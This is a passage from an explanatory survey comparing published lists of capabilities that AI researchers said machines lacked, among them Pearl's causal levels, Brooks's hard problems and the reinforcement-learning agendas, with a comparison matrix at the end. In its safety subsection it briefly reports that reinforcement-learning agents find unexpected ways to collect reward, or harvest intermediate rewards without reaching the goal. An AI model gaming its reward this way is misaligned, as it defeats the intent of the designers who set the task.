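Causality is one of ten entries on each of these lists, but Pearl's whole list is about it. He sorted questions into three levels and said that answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one.

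- *Association*, written P(y | x), is the probability of y in cases where x is observed to be true. A typical question is what a symptom reveals about a disease.
- *Intervention*, written P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if someone makes x true. For example, if I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
- *Counterfactuals*, written P(yₓ | x′, y′), give the probability that y would have happened under x, when what actually happened was x′ and y′. For example, would my headache have gone away without the aspirin?

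Pearl placed deep learning at the level of association, alongside ordinary curve-fitting. He argued that a shop owner can't learn from her sales records what would happen if she doubled the price. Even if the price was once that high, customers may have had different reasons for buying then.

A small example shows how far the first two levels can differ. The set-up comes from Pearl's *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), a revised version of his list, but the numbers are invented. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have an illness and some of them choose to take a drug.

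| | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Women | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 48 (48%) | 100 | 62 (62%) |

Of the people who took the drug, 48% recovered, compared with 62% of those who didn't. An insurer can use these figures to predict recoveries, but a doctor who used them to decide on treatment would make a mistake, because both men and women recovered more often with the drug. The drug looks harmful in the totals because most of the people who took it were men, and men recovered less often with or without it.

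If sex is the only thing that affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, the doctor can calculate the interventional probability by weighting the rate for each sex by its share of all patients:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 50%

The drug therefore raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, although people who took it recovered less often.

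This calculation depends on a causal assumption that isn't in the table. The same numbers could also describe a case where the first row stands for patients with high blood pressure after treatment and the second for patients with normal blood pressure. In this case, the drug raises blood pressure, and nothing that affects recovery influenced who took it. The drug harms patients through this side effect, and weighting the rows would hide the harm. The correct interventional probabilities are 48% and 62%, so the doctor should withhold the drug. Both causal explanations fit the same 200 records but lead to opposite advice. A program given only the numbers can't choose between them, even with a million more records of the same kind.

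A randomized trial could settle what the drug does on average, but not what would have happened to a particular patient. Suppose a trial finds that 40 of every 100 men recover with the drug and 30 without it. If the drug never harms anyone, the 30 who would recover without it are all among the 40, so there is a 75% chance that a man who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway. If it cures some men and harms others, the two groups might not overlap at all, and the chance could be zero. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the trial because no man can both take the drug and not take it.

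Mathematicians later made the argument precise in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. According to *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023), for any causal model there is another that gives the same answers to questions of association but different answers about interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) confirms that observation never settles all questions about interventions without further assumptions. Interventions can settle counterfactuals in special cases, for instance if nothing in the model is random. But *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives the theorem in a form that implies such cases have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost certainly not be one of them.

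This part of Pearl's case is proven mathematically. How much it limits a real machine depends on what information the machine gets, and a program that reads reports of randomized trials gets some information about interventions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places the usual forms of learning from fixed data at the level of association, but it places the *multi-armed bandit* at the level of intervention, because this is a program that repeatedly chooses among actions and observes the result of each choice.

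### Pearl's seven tasks

The seven tasks that Pearl credited to his own tools are these:

1. State causal assumptions in a form that people can inspect and, where possible, test against data.
2. Control for *confounding*, the influence of common causes such as sex in the drug example.
3. Answer counterfactual questions, such as what Joe would earn if he had spent one more year at college.
4. Separate direct effects from those that pass through something else, such as blood pressure.
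5. Apply what was learned in one environment to another, and correct for unrepresentative samples.
6. Draw sound conclusions when data are missing, for instance because patients dropped out of a study.
7. Find the causal models that are compatible with a set of data.

The fifth task is close to what Marcus said about transfer and a changing world. Pearl argued that a system can adapt only if it knows which mechanism has changed, and that associations don't reveal this. Several of the other tasks are statisticians' work, and many intelligent adults couldn't do them.

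Pearl's tools also don't do everything a machine would need to do on its own. They take a diagram of causes and effects, a question and some data, and calculate an answer if one exists. In the drug example, as Pearl acknowledged, the data can neither support nor refute the diagram, so the answer depends entirely on whoever drew it. Only the seventh task concerns getting a diagram from data. It requires its own assumptions, and it narrows the possible diagrams enough to answer causal questions only in certain circumstances. In his 2019 version, Pearl called an understanding of cause and effect necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence.

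### Brooks's seven hard things

Most of these gaps would matter as much to a program without a body as to a robot. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), Brooks judged AI by two imagined systems, a robot that looks after an elderly person at home and a planner that could design a dialysis ward. He then listed seven things that AI could hardly do, and warned that the later ones were more speculative.

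Brooks put *real perception* first. A few pieces of tape had made one vision system for cars read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People would notice that the sign was red. To see red reliably, they use *colour constancy*, which keeps an object's apparent colour steady as the light changes. It draws on shadows, nearby surfaces and knowledge of what colour things ought to be. Brooks guessed that human perception has perhaps a hundred such tricks.

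For *real manipulation*, he compared a robot hand he had programmed in the late 1970s with one his company was selling in 2017. Both had two parallel fingers that slid together and apart. He noted that a person with a cheap plastic reach grabber is more dexterous than any robot hand ever made, which suggests that better control mattered at least as much as better hands.

The next three items need common sense and a rough mental simulation of the world. To *read a book*, a machine must supply everything the author expected readers to know. To *diagnose and repair* things, a care robot should notice that the toilet doesn't flush or that the power is out. Brooks knew of no robot that would notice if the roof had blown off the house. *Relating human and robot behaviour to maps* includes finding the way without satellite navigation and predicting how patients and staff would move around a ward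 that hasn't been built yet. He thought this item was the closest of the seven to being solved, because video games already do something similar.

His sixth item was to *write or debug a computer program*. Brooks wrote a short routine that reverses a list, replaced all the meaningful names with single letters, and sent it to two colleagues. One ran experiments on it and guessed that it stepped through a list. The other worked out what it did by reasoning about the code and simulating it on paper. Brooks said AI was "not even in the same galaxy" as this ability. He argued that if any system had it, every programmer would already be using that system.

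The last item was to *bond with humans*. In the 1990s Brooks's student Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head that responded to faces, movement and tone of voice but understood no words. A volunteer who didn't know this took turns speaking with it and showed it his watch. Kismet shows how readily people treat a machine as a companion, but Brooks was asking about empathy in both directions, and Kismet isn't evidence that the robot felt any.

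### Four children and no tests

Brooks chose four nearer-term goals in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018) and defined each by what a child of a certain age can do.

- *The object recognition of a two-year-old.* A child can recognize a chair unlike any she has seen, or decide that a rock will do as a seat. After seeing one drawing of a giraffe, she can recognize a real one.
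- *The language understanding of a four-year-old.* A child can follow a conversation among several people, make sense of unfinished sentences and strong accents, and talk about things that are only hypothetical.
- *The manual dexterity of a six-year-old.* A child can tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks, fold clothes and pick up a cat safely.
- *The social understanding of an eight-year-old.* Suppose a child and another person both see a toy elephant in box A. The other person leaves, and an experimenter moves the toy to box B. The child knows that the person will come back and look in box A.

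Brooks refused to turn these goals into tests, partly because he thought competitions encourage groupthink and gaming of the rules. Crude chatbots had ended up winning the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He wanted informed people to judge a system after spending a long time with both the system and children of the right age.

Brooks also distinguished *performance*, doing well on a particular task, from *competence*, the general ability that people usually need to do well on it. Examiners can rely on this connection because their candidates are human. His example was a 1961 program by James Slagle that outperformed MIT students on first-year calculus. A student with the same result could have done many other things, but the program solved only one kind of problem. In 2018 Brooks was "supremely confident" that it would take more than fifty years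 for an AI program to meet all the requirements for an MIT degree.

Marcus, by contrast, wanted new and harder tests. He suggested having machines answer open questions about any video, take an eighth-grade science exam, carry skills from one game to another, or assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions. Brooks objected to two of these. He said a program could pass the eighth-grade exam without being anywhere near human level. He also said that when a robot assembled IKEA furniture, graduate students had unpacked the parts and rerun the program until it worked once. Testing the robot in an unfamiliar house with unfamiliar furniture would answer much of the second objection, and Marcus had already ruled out vast amounts of trial and error.

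Brooks was right that a good score can mislead, as the Breakout and reading experiments also show. But without agreed tests, informed people can disagree about whether a machine matches a four-year-old and have no way to settle it. His remark about programming is easier to check, because anyone can find out whether programmers use such a system.

### Where the critics agreed

All three wanted machines to use an internal model of the world to work out what would happen. For Pearl this meant imagining actions nobody had taken. For Brooks it meant the rough simulation people use to repair a house or understand a program. Marcus wanted a machine to watch a video and say what would happen if the villain succeeded.

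None of these critics proposed abandoning deep learning. Marcus wanted to combine it with symbols and rules, and Pearl wanted data and causal models to work together. Brooks thought researchers would make progress sooner by building in some important modules, and he reprinted Marcus's ten components as an example. Marcus and Brooks therefore both favoured built-in components, but the list was Marcus's alone.

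The critics' lists differ largely by profession. Only Brooks, a roboticist whose student built the social robot Kismet, asked for skilled hands and a bond with people. Marcus asked for the variables and nested structures that he had studied since the 1990s. Pearl asked only for causal reasoning, with no separate entry for vision, language or movement. Specialists know the problems of their own field best, so this pattern alone doesn't make an item doubtful. But Pearl said his field could already supply all seven things he listed. Brooks named dexterity after his field had failed to achieve it for four decades.

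## What did researchers on reinforcement learning and rational agents say was missing?

Three of the ten lists come from researchers on reinforcement learning and rational agents. A reinforcement learning agent has to act while it is still learning, and these researchers mostly listed what such an agent would need.

- Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, asked for an intuitive understanding of the physical world, efficient learning, the transfer of learning to new situations, and imagination and planning.
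- Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, asked for networks that learn well one step at a time, features that help later learning to generalize, planning with learned models, agents that choose their own tasks, a form of curiosity, and safety in the physical world.
- Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, wrote that superhuman AI would need several breakthroughs. In an interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he listed four: real understanding of language, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, planning over long periods by thinking at many levels of abstraction, and managing one's own thinking.

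Hassabis and colleagues had a fifth heading, "virtual brain analytics", for studying neural networks with the methods of neuroscience, such as disabling part of a network to see what changes. This would help people understand an agent but wouldn't give it a new ability, so it doesn't count as a missing capability.

Sutton and Barto described their six issues as guesses about what would still need to be solved if everything they had outlined in the book worked. Some of those ideas were unfinished, such as planning with actions of different lengths, so their list leaves out some gaps that the same chapter describes.

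### Learning without losing what came before

Sutton and Barto first asked for "powerful parametric function approximation methods that work well in fully incremental and online settings". A parametric function approximator is a formula with adjustable numbers, such as a neural network, that estimates something the agent needs to know. Learning is online and incremental if the agent adjusts those numbers after every step instead of training on a large stored dataset.

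Deep networks did badly at this because new learning tended to replace old learning. A network uses the same weights in many situations. If a robot spends an hour in the kitchen, each adjustment makes the weights fit the kitchen better, and nothing prevents it from undoing what the robot learned earlier in the bedroom.

DQN, the Atari program, gets around the problem with a *replay buffer*, which stores some of its past experience. The program keeps training on random samples from the buffer, which mix old experiences with new ones. Hassabis and colleagues compared the buffer to a very primitive version of the hippocampus, the part of the brain that stores new experiences quickly and replays them during sleep or rest so that other areas can learn them gradually. Sutton and Barto considered replay a workaround, and complained that most deep learning research was working around the limitation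 instead of removing it.

Hassabis and colleagues also described a method called elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned one task, the method estimates how much that task depends on each weight. While the network learns a second task, the method in effect adds a penalty to the error for every weight that moves:

penalty = k(w − w*)²

Here w is the weight, w* is its value after the first task, and k is large if the first task depends on that weight. Moving a weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the error if k is 100, but only 0.01 if k is 1. The network therefore learns the second task mostly by changing weights that the first doesn't depend on.

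According to Hassabis and colleagues, elastic weight consolidation allowed deep reinforcement learning networks to learn continually at large scale. They still called forgetting a significant challenge, but they discussed it as current work and did not list it among their areas for future research. A year later, Sutton and Barto wrote that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that removed this limitation and kept the advantages of deep learning. Their standard was stricter. Elastic weight consolidation protects what a network learned on one task when the next begins, but an agent that learns from a continuous stream of experience may have no clear point at which one task ends.

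### Making earlier learning useful

Sutton and Barto also wanted agents to learn features that make later learning faster and more general. A *feature* is an aspect of a situation that the agent picks out, such as a wall ahead. They noted that researchers had worked on this problem since the 1950s and 1960s, and admitted that there might be no solution. They were "unconvinced" by the view of some people that deep learning had already solved it, with DQN as an example.

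The problem is harder for an agent whose sensors show only part of its surroundings. A robot facing a blank wall can't tell from the image which room it is in, but it could work this out if it remembered which way it had turned. It can't keep its whole history, so it needs a short summary that it updates at every step:

Sₜ₊₁ = u(Sₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁)

The function u computes the new summary S from the old summary, the action A the agent just took and the observation O that followed. Ideally, the summary lets the agent predict the future as well as the full history would. Sutton and Barto treated the search for good features as the problem of learning u. They suggested training a network on many extra predictions, such as how the image will change or what the next reward will be, because features that help with some predictions may help with others. In several experiments this greatly sped up learning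 on the main task, but no theorem guarantees a speedup.

Hassabis and colleagues divided the same problem into efficient learning and transfer. They took their example of efficient learning, the Characters Challenge, from Lake and colleagues, so the agreement between the two lists is not entirely independent. For agents, they described episodic control. For each action, the agent stores situations in which it took that action and the highest total reward that followed. In a new situation, it finds the most similar entries for each action, averages their rewards, and takes the action with the highest average. A single success can therefore change its behaviour at once, whereas DQN has to make many small adjustments to its weights. Agents with episodic control learned much faster than ordinary deep networks, particularly early in training.

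Transfer, or applying what was learned in one setting to another, was less well understood. Someone who can drive a car can usually manage an unfamiliar vehicle, and someone who can chair a committee can usually handle an unfamiliar social situation. One type of network had used what it learned in one video game to learn another quickly, and had carried skills from a simulated robot to a real robot arm. But Hassabis and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how people or animals transfer abstract knowledge, so neuroscience had less to offer here than on memory.

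Russell wanted machines to build up concepts and theories instead of always starting from scratch. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) later gave science as an example of a structure of well-defined ideas that people ultimately learned from data. He was asking for more than the useful features a network learns, which may have no names and no use outside that network. A scientist can state a theory, and other people can apply it to problems that its author never considered.

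### Planning with a learned model

Hassabis and colleagues criticized model-free agents such as DQN for needing a great deal of experience and for not responding when an outcome changes in value. Suppose an agent has learned to turn left because there is food on the left. If the food spoils, the agent will keep turning left until enough bad experiences have lowered its estimate of the value of doing so. An agent with a model of its environment can work out that turning left leads to the food and that spoiled food isn't worth getting.

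Some animals seem to plan in this way. Scrub jays take account of future conditions when they store food. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus resembles the activity seen when it later runs along the available paths. These findings make it plausible that brains plan by simulation, though Hassabis and colleagues said it was still uncertain what guides the simulation.

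Programs that planned well in 2018 usually got their model from people. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, was given the rules, so it always knew what position a move would lead to. Sutton and Barto said that agents rarely learned a model from data and then planned with it. A learned model has to be selective, because planning becomes almost useless if the model includes details about actions the agent is unlikely to take. Small errors also add up. A model with a 99% chance of being right at each step has about a 37% chance of being right for a hundred steps in a row, if its errors are independent.

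Hassabis and colleagues asked for an intuitive understanding of the physical world, which is a model of this kind and largely overlaps with the intuitive physics on Lake and colleagues' list. One existing network could predict how bouncing balls would move and collide, but its input was a description of the objects and their relations. An agent with a camera would first have to find the objects. Hassabis and colleagues wanted agents to learn rich models from experience, without researchers building in much knowledge, whereas Marcus proposed ten components to build in.

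### Actions at many levels

Russell told getAbstract that planning over long periods was the most important of the four breakthroughs he listed. AlphaGo could think 60 or more moves ahead, but a person driving to work makes tens of millions of decisions about how to move. People manage this by thinking at dozens of levels, from tiny movements of the steering wheel to a week-long project or bringing up children. Sutton and Barto similarly said that muscle twitches would be the wrong level for planning a flight across a continent, though they may be the right level for throwing a dart.

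Their textbook describes a way to plan at several levels with *options*. An option is a course of action that an agent can choose as if it were a single action. It has three parts:

- an *initiation set*, the situations in which the agent can start it;
- a *policy*, the rule that chooses each step along the way;
- a *termination condition*, the probability of stopping in each situation.

Sutton and Barto define an option as a policy paired with a termination condition. In place of the initiation set, they use Ω(s), the set of options available in situation s. An ordinary action counts as an option that always stops after one step.

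To plan with an option ω, the agent needs to know how much reward it will collect along the way and where it will end up. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number γ, which is usually slightly below one. If Rₖ is the reward at step k and the option stops after τ steps, the two parts of the model are

r(s, ω) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(τ−1) R_τ]

p(s′ | s, ω) = Σₖ γᵏ Pr(the option stops in s′ after k steps)

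where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. If v(s′) is the value of being in situation s′, then choosing the option is worth

r(s, ω) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, ω) v(s′)

Sutton and Barto mention a vacuum-cleaning robot that must return to its charger before its battery runs out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot is in a bedroom three moves from the charger. The option "go to the charger" can start anywhere except at the charger, moves the robot one step closer each time, and stops when the robot arrives. The robot loses 1 point per move and gets 10 points for reaching the charger, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The three moves contribute −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 points and the arrival contributes 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the option is worth 4.58 points.

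A second option, "finish the bedroom", takes two steps and earns 1 point per step. It leaves the robot in the bedroom with a weaker battery, a situation worth 3 points. This option is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 3 = 4.33, so the robot should go to the charger.

The robot had to compare only two numbers. If it had planned move by move, with four possible moves at each step, there would have been 64 sequences of three moves and more than a billion billion sequences of thirty. But a robot that considers only its options may miss a better plan that none of them allows. It also needs models of those options. Sutton and Barto explained how an agent might learn them, but said that putting all the pieces together was beyond the state of the art.

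### Choosing tasks and choosing what to think about

In the robot example, a person decided that "go to the charger" would be a useful option. The formalism covers how to use a high-level action but not how an agent could discover one. Discovery was the harder part of Russell's request, and Sutton and Barto addressed it in their fourth issue, automating the choice of tasks an agent works on. An agent might practise subtasks of a known job, or develop skills that could be useful in jobs it hasn't been given yet.

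They also wanted agents to choose what to predict. For example, a robot could predict how likely its battery is to run out if it heads for the charger now. To set up this prediction, it has to choose a signal to predict, a way of behaving and a stopping point. If the signal is 1 when the battery dies and 0 otherwise, and the prediction stops when the battery dies or the robot reaches the charger, the signal's expected total is the probability of getting stranded. A designer could hardly calculate this probability in advance, because it depends on the house and the age of the battery, but could easily add a rule that sends the robot back as soon as the probability rises above zero. In 2018, people still chose such predictions by hand.

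The fifth issue, curiosity, concerns what an agent should do when no reward is available or its behaviour barely affects the reward. Sutton and Barto suggested that it could reward itself for making progress in learning, for finding something unexpected, or for discovering that it can change its surroundings. They compared the result to play. The choice among these internal rewards matters because an agent that rewarded itself only for surprise might forever watch television static, which is always new but teaches it nothing.

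Even an agent with good options and a good model has to decide which possibilities to examine. The remaining breakthrough on Russell's list was a system that directs its own thinking towards what is useful for the task. Go has far too many possible continuations to search, so programs and people both play well by examining a small part of them. A player who spends time on moves that nobody would make will choose badly. Go involves only one kind of move, but a person planning a week has to decide whether to think about meetings, travel or meals, and in how much detail. McCarthy asked for something similar in his entry on introspection.

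### Safety

Sutton and Barto called safety one of the most pressing areas for research and described two problems. The first is that a reward may not express what the designer wants. They said that anyone with experience of reinforcement learning had probably seen a system find an unexpected way to collect reward. Adding rewards for useful intermediate steps can make this worse, because the agent may collect them and never reach the goal. The second problem is that an agent needs enough experience to become good at its task, but it mustn't harm people or damage its surroundings while it learns. Engineers who build automatic controllers for aircraft and chemical plants already had methods for managing this risk, and Sutton and Barto wanted researchers to adapt them.

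A designer can't always solve the first problem by making the agent's goal identical to the intended one, because an agent with limited senses and limited time to learn may do better with a substitute goal. People, for example, can't directly sense how nutritious most foods are, so evolution gave them a liking for certain tastes. That liking works fairly well but can mislead them when their surroundings change.

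Russell did not include safety among his four breakthroughs, although he spent two of the three parts of his book on the dangers of AI and how to keep machines beneficial. He told getAbstract that a machine should remain uncertain about what people want, so that it asks before doing something drastic and allows people to switch it off. He was worried because he thought a machine could become extremely capable without this property. Sutton and Barto's list had a different purpose, which was to set out what an agent needs for use in the real world, so it included safety.

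### Language and facts

Of these three lists, only Russell's includes language. Russell wrote in 2022 that language systems processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any person has ever read, but that their understanding was brittle and often "parrot-like". He called it overly optimistic to think that more data or computing power would be enough. He expected researchers to return, over the next decade, to systems built from well-defined parts and based on logic and probability, with deep learning connecting them to raw images and sounds. He admitted that many of his colleagues disagreed.

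Neither of the other lists asks for a store of everyday facts. Hassabis and colleagues wanted something more like an infant's grasp of objects. Sutton and Barto treated knowledge largely as predictions about what an agent would experience if it behaved in a certain way. Someone would have had to give McCarthy's programs a sentence stating that batteries run down. Sutton and Barto's robot would instead have a number that rises with the danger of its battery running down, and it could check that number against what happens.

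Learning from experience works best for things an agent meets often. Davis and Marcus's robot waiter can't learn this way about rare cases it never meets, such as the cockroach in the wine glass. It would have to work out what to do from other things it knows, or learn it from people. An agent that could read and understand language would also have access to what people have experienced. That may be why Russell, who wanted machines to accumulate theories, was the one who listed language understanding.

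### Clune's case against assembling the parts

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, wrote a much longer list to argue against working through such lists by hand. A table in *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) has 58 possible building blocks of general AI, and he called it "very partial". Some are abilities that other authors had listed, such as causal reasoning, planning, continual learning and language. Others are technical devices, such as learning rates and ways of setting a network's initial weights.

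Clune argued that researchers who follow what he called the manual path have to find the right version of every block, including blocks that nobody has thought of yet, and then combine them all. A block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, and 58 blocks make 1,653 possible pairs, without counting different versions or larger groups. The most ambitious projects he knew of had combined about six to thirteen blocks. He also thought that the scientific system was badly suited to the job because it rewards small teams for publishing several papers a year.

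His alternative was an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, that learns as much as possible for itself. It would search for good network designs, learn how to learn, and create its own training environments. His main evidence came from computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, then designed features by hand and let programs learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the whole system, which worked better. He also cited Sutton's argument that simple methods that can use huge amounts of computing power work best in the long run.

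Hassabis and colleagues had recommended studying the brain because it is the only proof that human-level intelligence is possible. Clune similarly cited evolution as proof that a simple process can produce the human mind without anyone designing the parts. But evolution needed what he called unfathomable amounts of computation, so its success doesn't show that engineers would have enough computation to do something similar. The history of computer vision is also weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers there had plenty of labelled images and a clear measure of success. Clune was very uncertain, but thought his path was more likely than the manual path to reach human-level intelligence first.

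Clune's argument is strongest against treating a gap list as a list of parts to build separately, and weaker against a list of requirements such as McCarthy's. He suggested that an AI-GA could learn causal reasoning, planning and an understanding of other minds, so he evidently expected these abilities to be useful however a machine acquired them.

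## Which missing capabilities did nearly every list name?

The ten lists contain 63 entries in total and rarely use the same words for the same capability, so counting agreements requires deciding which entries match. An *item* is one missing capability, combining all the entries that describe it.

### When do two entries ask for the same thing?

A workable rule is to count two entries as one item if the same test would settle both, and as two if a machine could pass the test for one but fail the test for the other. For example, McCarthy asked for nonmonotonic reasoning, and Davis and Marcus asked for plausible reasoning. One test would settle both: whether a machine that assumes a bird can fly drops that conclusion on learning the bird is a penguin. The two entries therefore count as one item.

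Chiatti, Motta and Daga (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Visual Intelligence in Service Robotics*, similarly matched terms when they combined the ingredients proposed by Lake and colleagues with those in a book on human vision by Donald Hoffman. They treated Hoffman's "spontaneous morphing" and Lake and colleagues' compositionality as one ingredient, because both terms describe how people see an object as parts in a certain arrangement.

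Ott (2019), in *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, doubted that researchers should divide intelligence into capabilities at all. He argued that the brain uses the same basic circuitry for every cognitive task, so researchers who build each ability separately may miss how the abilities work together. Matching by tests avoids part of this problem because a test measures what a machine can do, however it works inside. But one missing ability can still cause failures on several tests. For instance, Lake and colleagues thought machines might need compositional and causal representations before they could learn new tasks as quickly as people do.

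An item is *widely shared* if it is on at least six of the ten lists and in at least three of the four schools. It is *rarely named* if it is on at most three lists or in only one school. All other items are in a middle group. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so an item that barely meets one could easily have ended up in another group.

### One case worked through

Four lists included some understanding of the physical world. McCarthy wanted knowledge of the effects of actions, Lake and colleagues wanted intuitive physics, Gunning wanted an infant's grasp of objects, and Hassabis and colleagues wanted an intuitive understanding of the physical world.

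There is a good case for merging these entries. If a machine were shown or told about an everyday event, such as a cup of coffee tipping over, and couldn't say what would happen next, it would fail by the standards of all four. Gunning himself also linked the infant research to logic-based AI. He suggested that an infant's understanding of agents is a foundation for dealing with the frame problem, because it includes the knowledge that objects change only if an agent acts on them. Merged, the four entries make one item that appears on four lists from three schools.

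There is also a case for splitting them. McCarthy's problems come as descriptions, and some of the effects have little to do with moving objects, such as the janitor revealing a building's height in exchange for a barometer. A logical program could deduce this effect without being able to see anything. A baby who is surprised when a ball seems to pass through a wall has the opposite profile: she would pass Gunning's test but couldn't follow McCarthy's example. Splitting the entries gives two items:

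- predicting what visible objects will do, on three lists from two schools;
- working out the effects of actions that someone describes, on one list.

The merged item is in the middle group, but each of the two smaller items is rarely named. The choice of test therefore changes the result, even though the lists are the same.

The capabilities could be split even more finely. Gunning presented the block-tower research behind PhysNet as a sign of progress, but a network like that could pass a simple prediction test and still lack the flexibility that Lake and colleagues wanted. Chiatti and colleagues divided intuitive physics into knowledge of how large objects are, whether they are hollow or solid in shape, and which way up they usually stand. A robot could know that mugs are smaller than bins without knowing that coat stands are upright. If the tests were this narrow, almost nothing would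 be on two lists, and the disagreement would come entirely from how the items were split.

The sensible compromise is to use tests as broad as the researchers had in mind and check whether narrower ones would change the result. On this basis, all four entries belong under commonsense knowledge, which is where McCarthy put the effects of actions. He also had a separate entry on action, which belongs under causal and predictive models. Some entries count towards two items, such as intuitive physics, which Lake and colleagues described as an early kind of causal model.

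### The matrix

In the matrix below, a dot means the author asked for the capability in a list entry or while explaining one. A dot in brackets means the author took the capability for granted because logical languages already have it. The coding is this report's own, and another reader could reasonably code some cells differently.

| Item | McCarthy | Davis and Marcus | Lake and colleagues | Gunning | Marcus | Pearl | Brooks | Hassabis and colleagues | Sutton and Barto | Russell | Share of lists | Share of schools |
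|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | ● | ● | | | 70% | 4 of 4 |
| Learning from few examples and reusing what was learned | | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 80% | 3 of 4 |
| Causal and predictive models | ● | | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | 80% | 4 of 4 |
| Understanding language | | | | ● | ● | | ● | | | ● | 40% | 3 of 4 |
| Hierarchical action | | | ● | | ● | | | | ● | ● | 40% | 3 of 4 |
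| Compositional structure | (●) | (●) | ● | | ● | | | | | | 20%, or 40% with brackets | 2 of 4, or 3 with brackets |
| Managing one's own thinking | ● | | ● | | | | | | | ● | 30% | 3 of 4 |
| Plausible reasoning | ● | ● | | | | | | | | | 20% | 1 of 4 |
| Curiosity | | | ● | | | | | | ● | | 20% | 2 of 4 |
| Finding one's way | | | | ● | | | ● | | | | 20% | 2 of 4 |
| Reliable perception | | | | | ● | | ● | | | | 20% | 1 of 4 |

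Nine more items each appear on only one list. McCarthy listed languages for rough knowledge, elaboration tolerance, and contexts as objects. Brooks listed dexterity, programming, and bonding with people. Sutton and Barto listed continual learning and safety, and Pearl listed drawing sound conclusions from missing or unrepresentative data. The matrix leaves out Marcus's complaints that networks are opaque and hard to engineer with, because these are not missing abilities.

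Three items are widely shared: commonsense knowledge; learning from few examples and reusing what was learned; and causal and predictive models. None of them is on all ten lists.

### Do the three results hold up?

Commonsense knowledge is on seven lists. Russell's entry on language could make it eight, because readers need such knowledge to fill in much of what a text leaves unsaid. The item covers both objects and people, and a machine might understand one and not the other. Gunning proposed separate infant tests for objects and agents, but the question sets he recommended for adult knowledge covered both physical and social situations. Four of the seven lists, those of Davis and Marcus, Lake and colleagues, Gunning, and Brooks, deal directly with other people's goals and beliefs. If understanding other people were a separate item, it would be in the middle group.

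The learning item combines learning from few examples with reusing earlier knowledge, which Marcus listed separately, as did Hassabis and colleagues. They are merged here because nobody can learn much from one example without using earlier knowledge. As Lake and colleagues pointed out, a single picture of an unfamiliar letter doesn't show how much the letter varies from one writer to another. People judge this from other letters they have seen. A test of reuse can also be an extreme case of learning from few examples. When researchers moved the paddle in Breakout, the program had to cope without any new examples.

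If learning from few examples and reuse are counted separately, learning from few examples is on five lists and just misses the cut-off, while reuse is on six and just meets it. This is the least secure of the three results. McCarthy could arguably be added, because his test for elaboration tolerance is so close to the altered goals in Frostbite, and that would bring the combined item to nine lists and all four schools. Elaboration tolerance is separate in the matrix because a program could pass McCarthy's test using knowledge that someone had typed in, without having learned anything.

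Causal and predictive models also cover two different abilities. The first is predicting what will follow from an action or event. Even counted separately, it is widely shared, appearing on six lists from all four schools: those of McCarthy, Lake and colleagues, Gunning, Brooks, Hassabis and colleagues, and Sutton and Barto. The second is telling causes from correlations, which is the main subject of the entries by Marcus and Pearl, both critics of deep learning. A model can have one ability without the other, as in Pearl's drug example.

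### The items in the middle

Language is on four lists. Gunning's is the most doubtful of these because he asked for a store of everyday facts rather than language understanding, although his librarian would need some language understanding to do its job. If his list doesn't count, language becomes a rarely named item. The count depends heavily on what each author chose to make an entry, since Lake and colleagues left language off their list even though they considered it central to human-like machines.

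Only Russell's list and Sutton and Barto's have a separate entry for hierarchical action, which means planning and acting at several levels of detail. Marcus mentioned it while discussing nested or compositional structure, as did Lake and colleagues. Marcus expected planning and motor control to need nested structure, as sentences do. Lake and colleagues described a version of DQN that received explicit representations of objects and treated reaching them as subgoals. By combining subgoals, it learned to play games that rarely give rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

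Under the strict rule, only two lists count as naming compositional structure as missing, Marcus's and the one by Lake and colleagues. Two more lists were by logicians, who took it for granted. Including them raises the count to four lists from three schools, which better reflects how many authors thought a machine needed it.

### How similar were the schools?

To compare two schools, one can divide the number of items they share by the number of items that either of them names:

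overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result is 0 if the schools share no items and 1 if they name exactly the same ones. A school names an item if the item appears on at least one of its lists. Of the 20 items, 7 are named by logic-based AI, 9 by cognitive science, 12 by the critics of deep learning, and 9 by reinforcement learning and rational agents.

| Schools | Shared items | Items that either names | Overlap |
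|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science; reinforcement learning and rational agents | 7 | 11 | 64% |
| Cognitive science; critics of deep learning | 7 | 14 | 50% |
| Critics of deep learning; reinforcement learning and rational agents | 5 | 16 | 31% |
| Logic-based AI; cognitive science | 3 | 13 | 23% |
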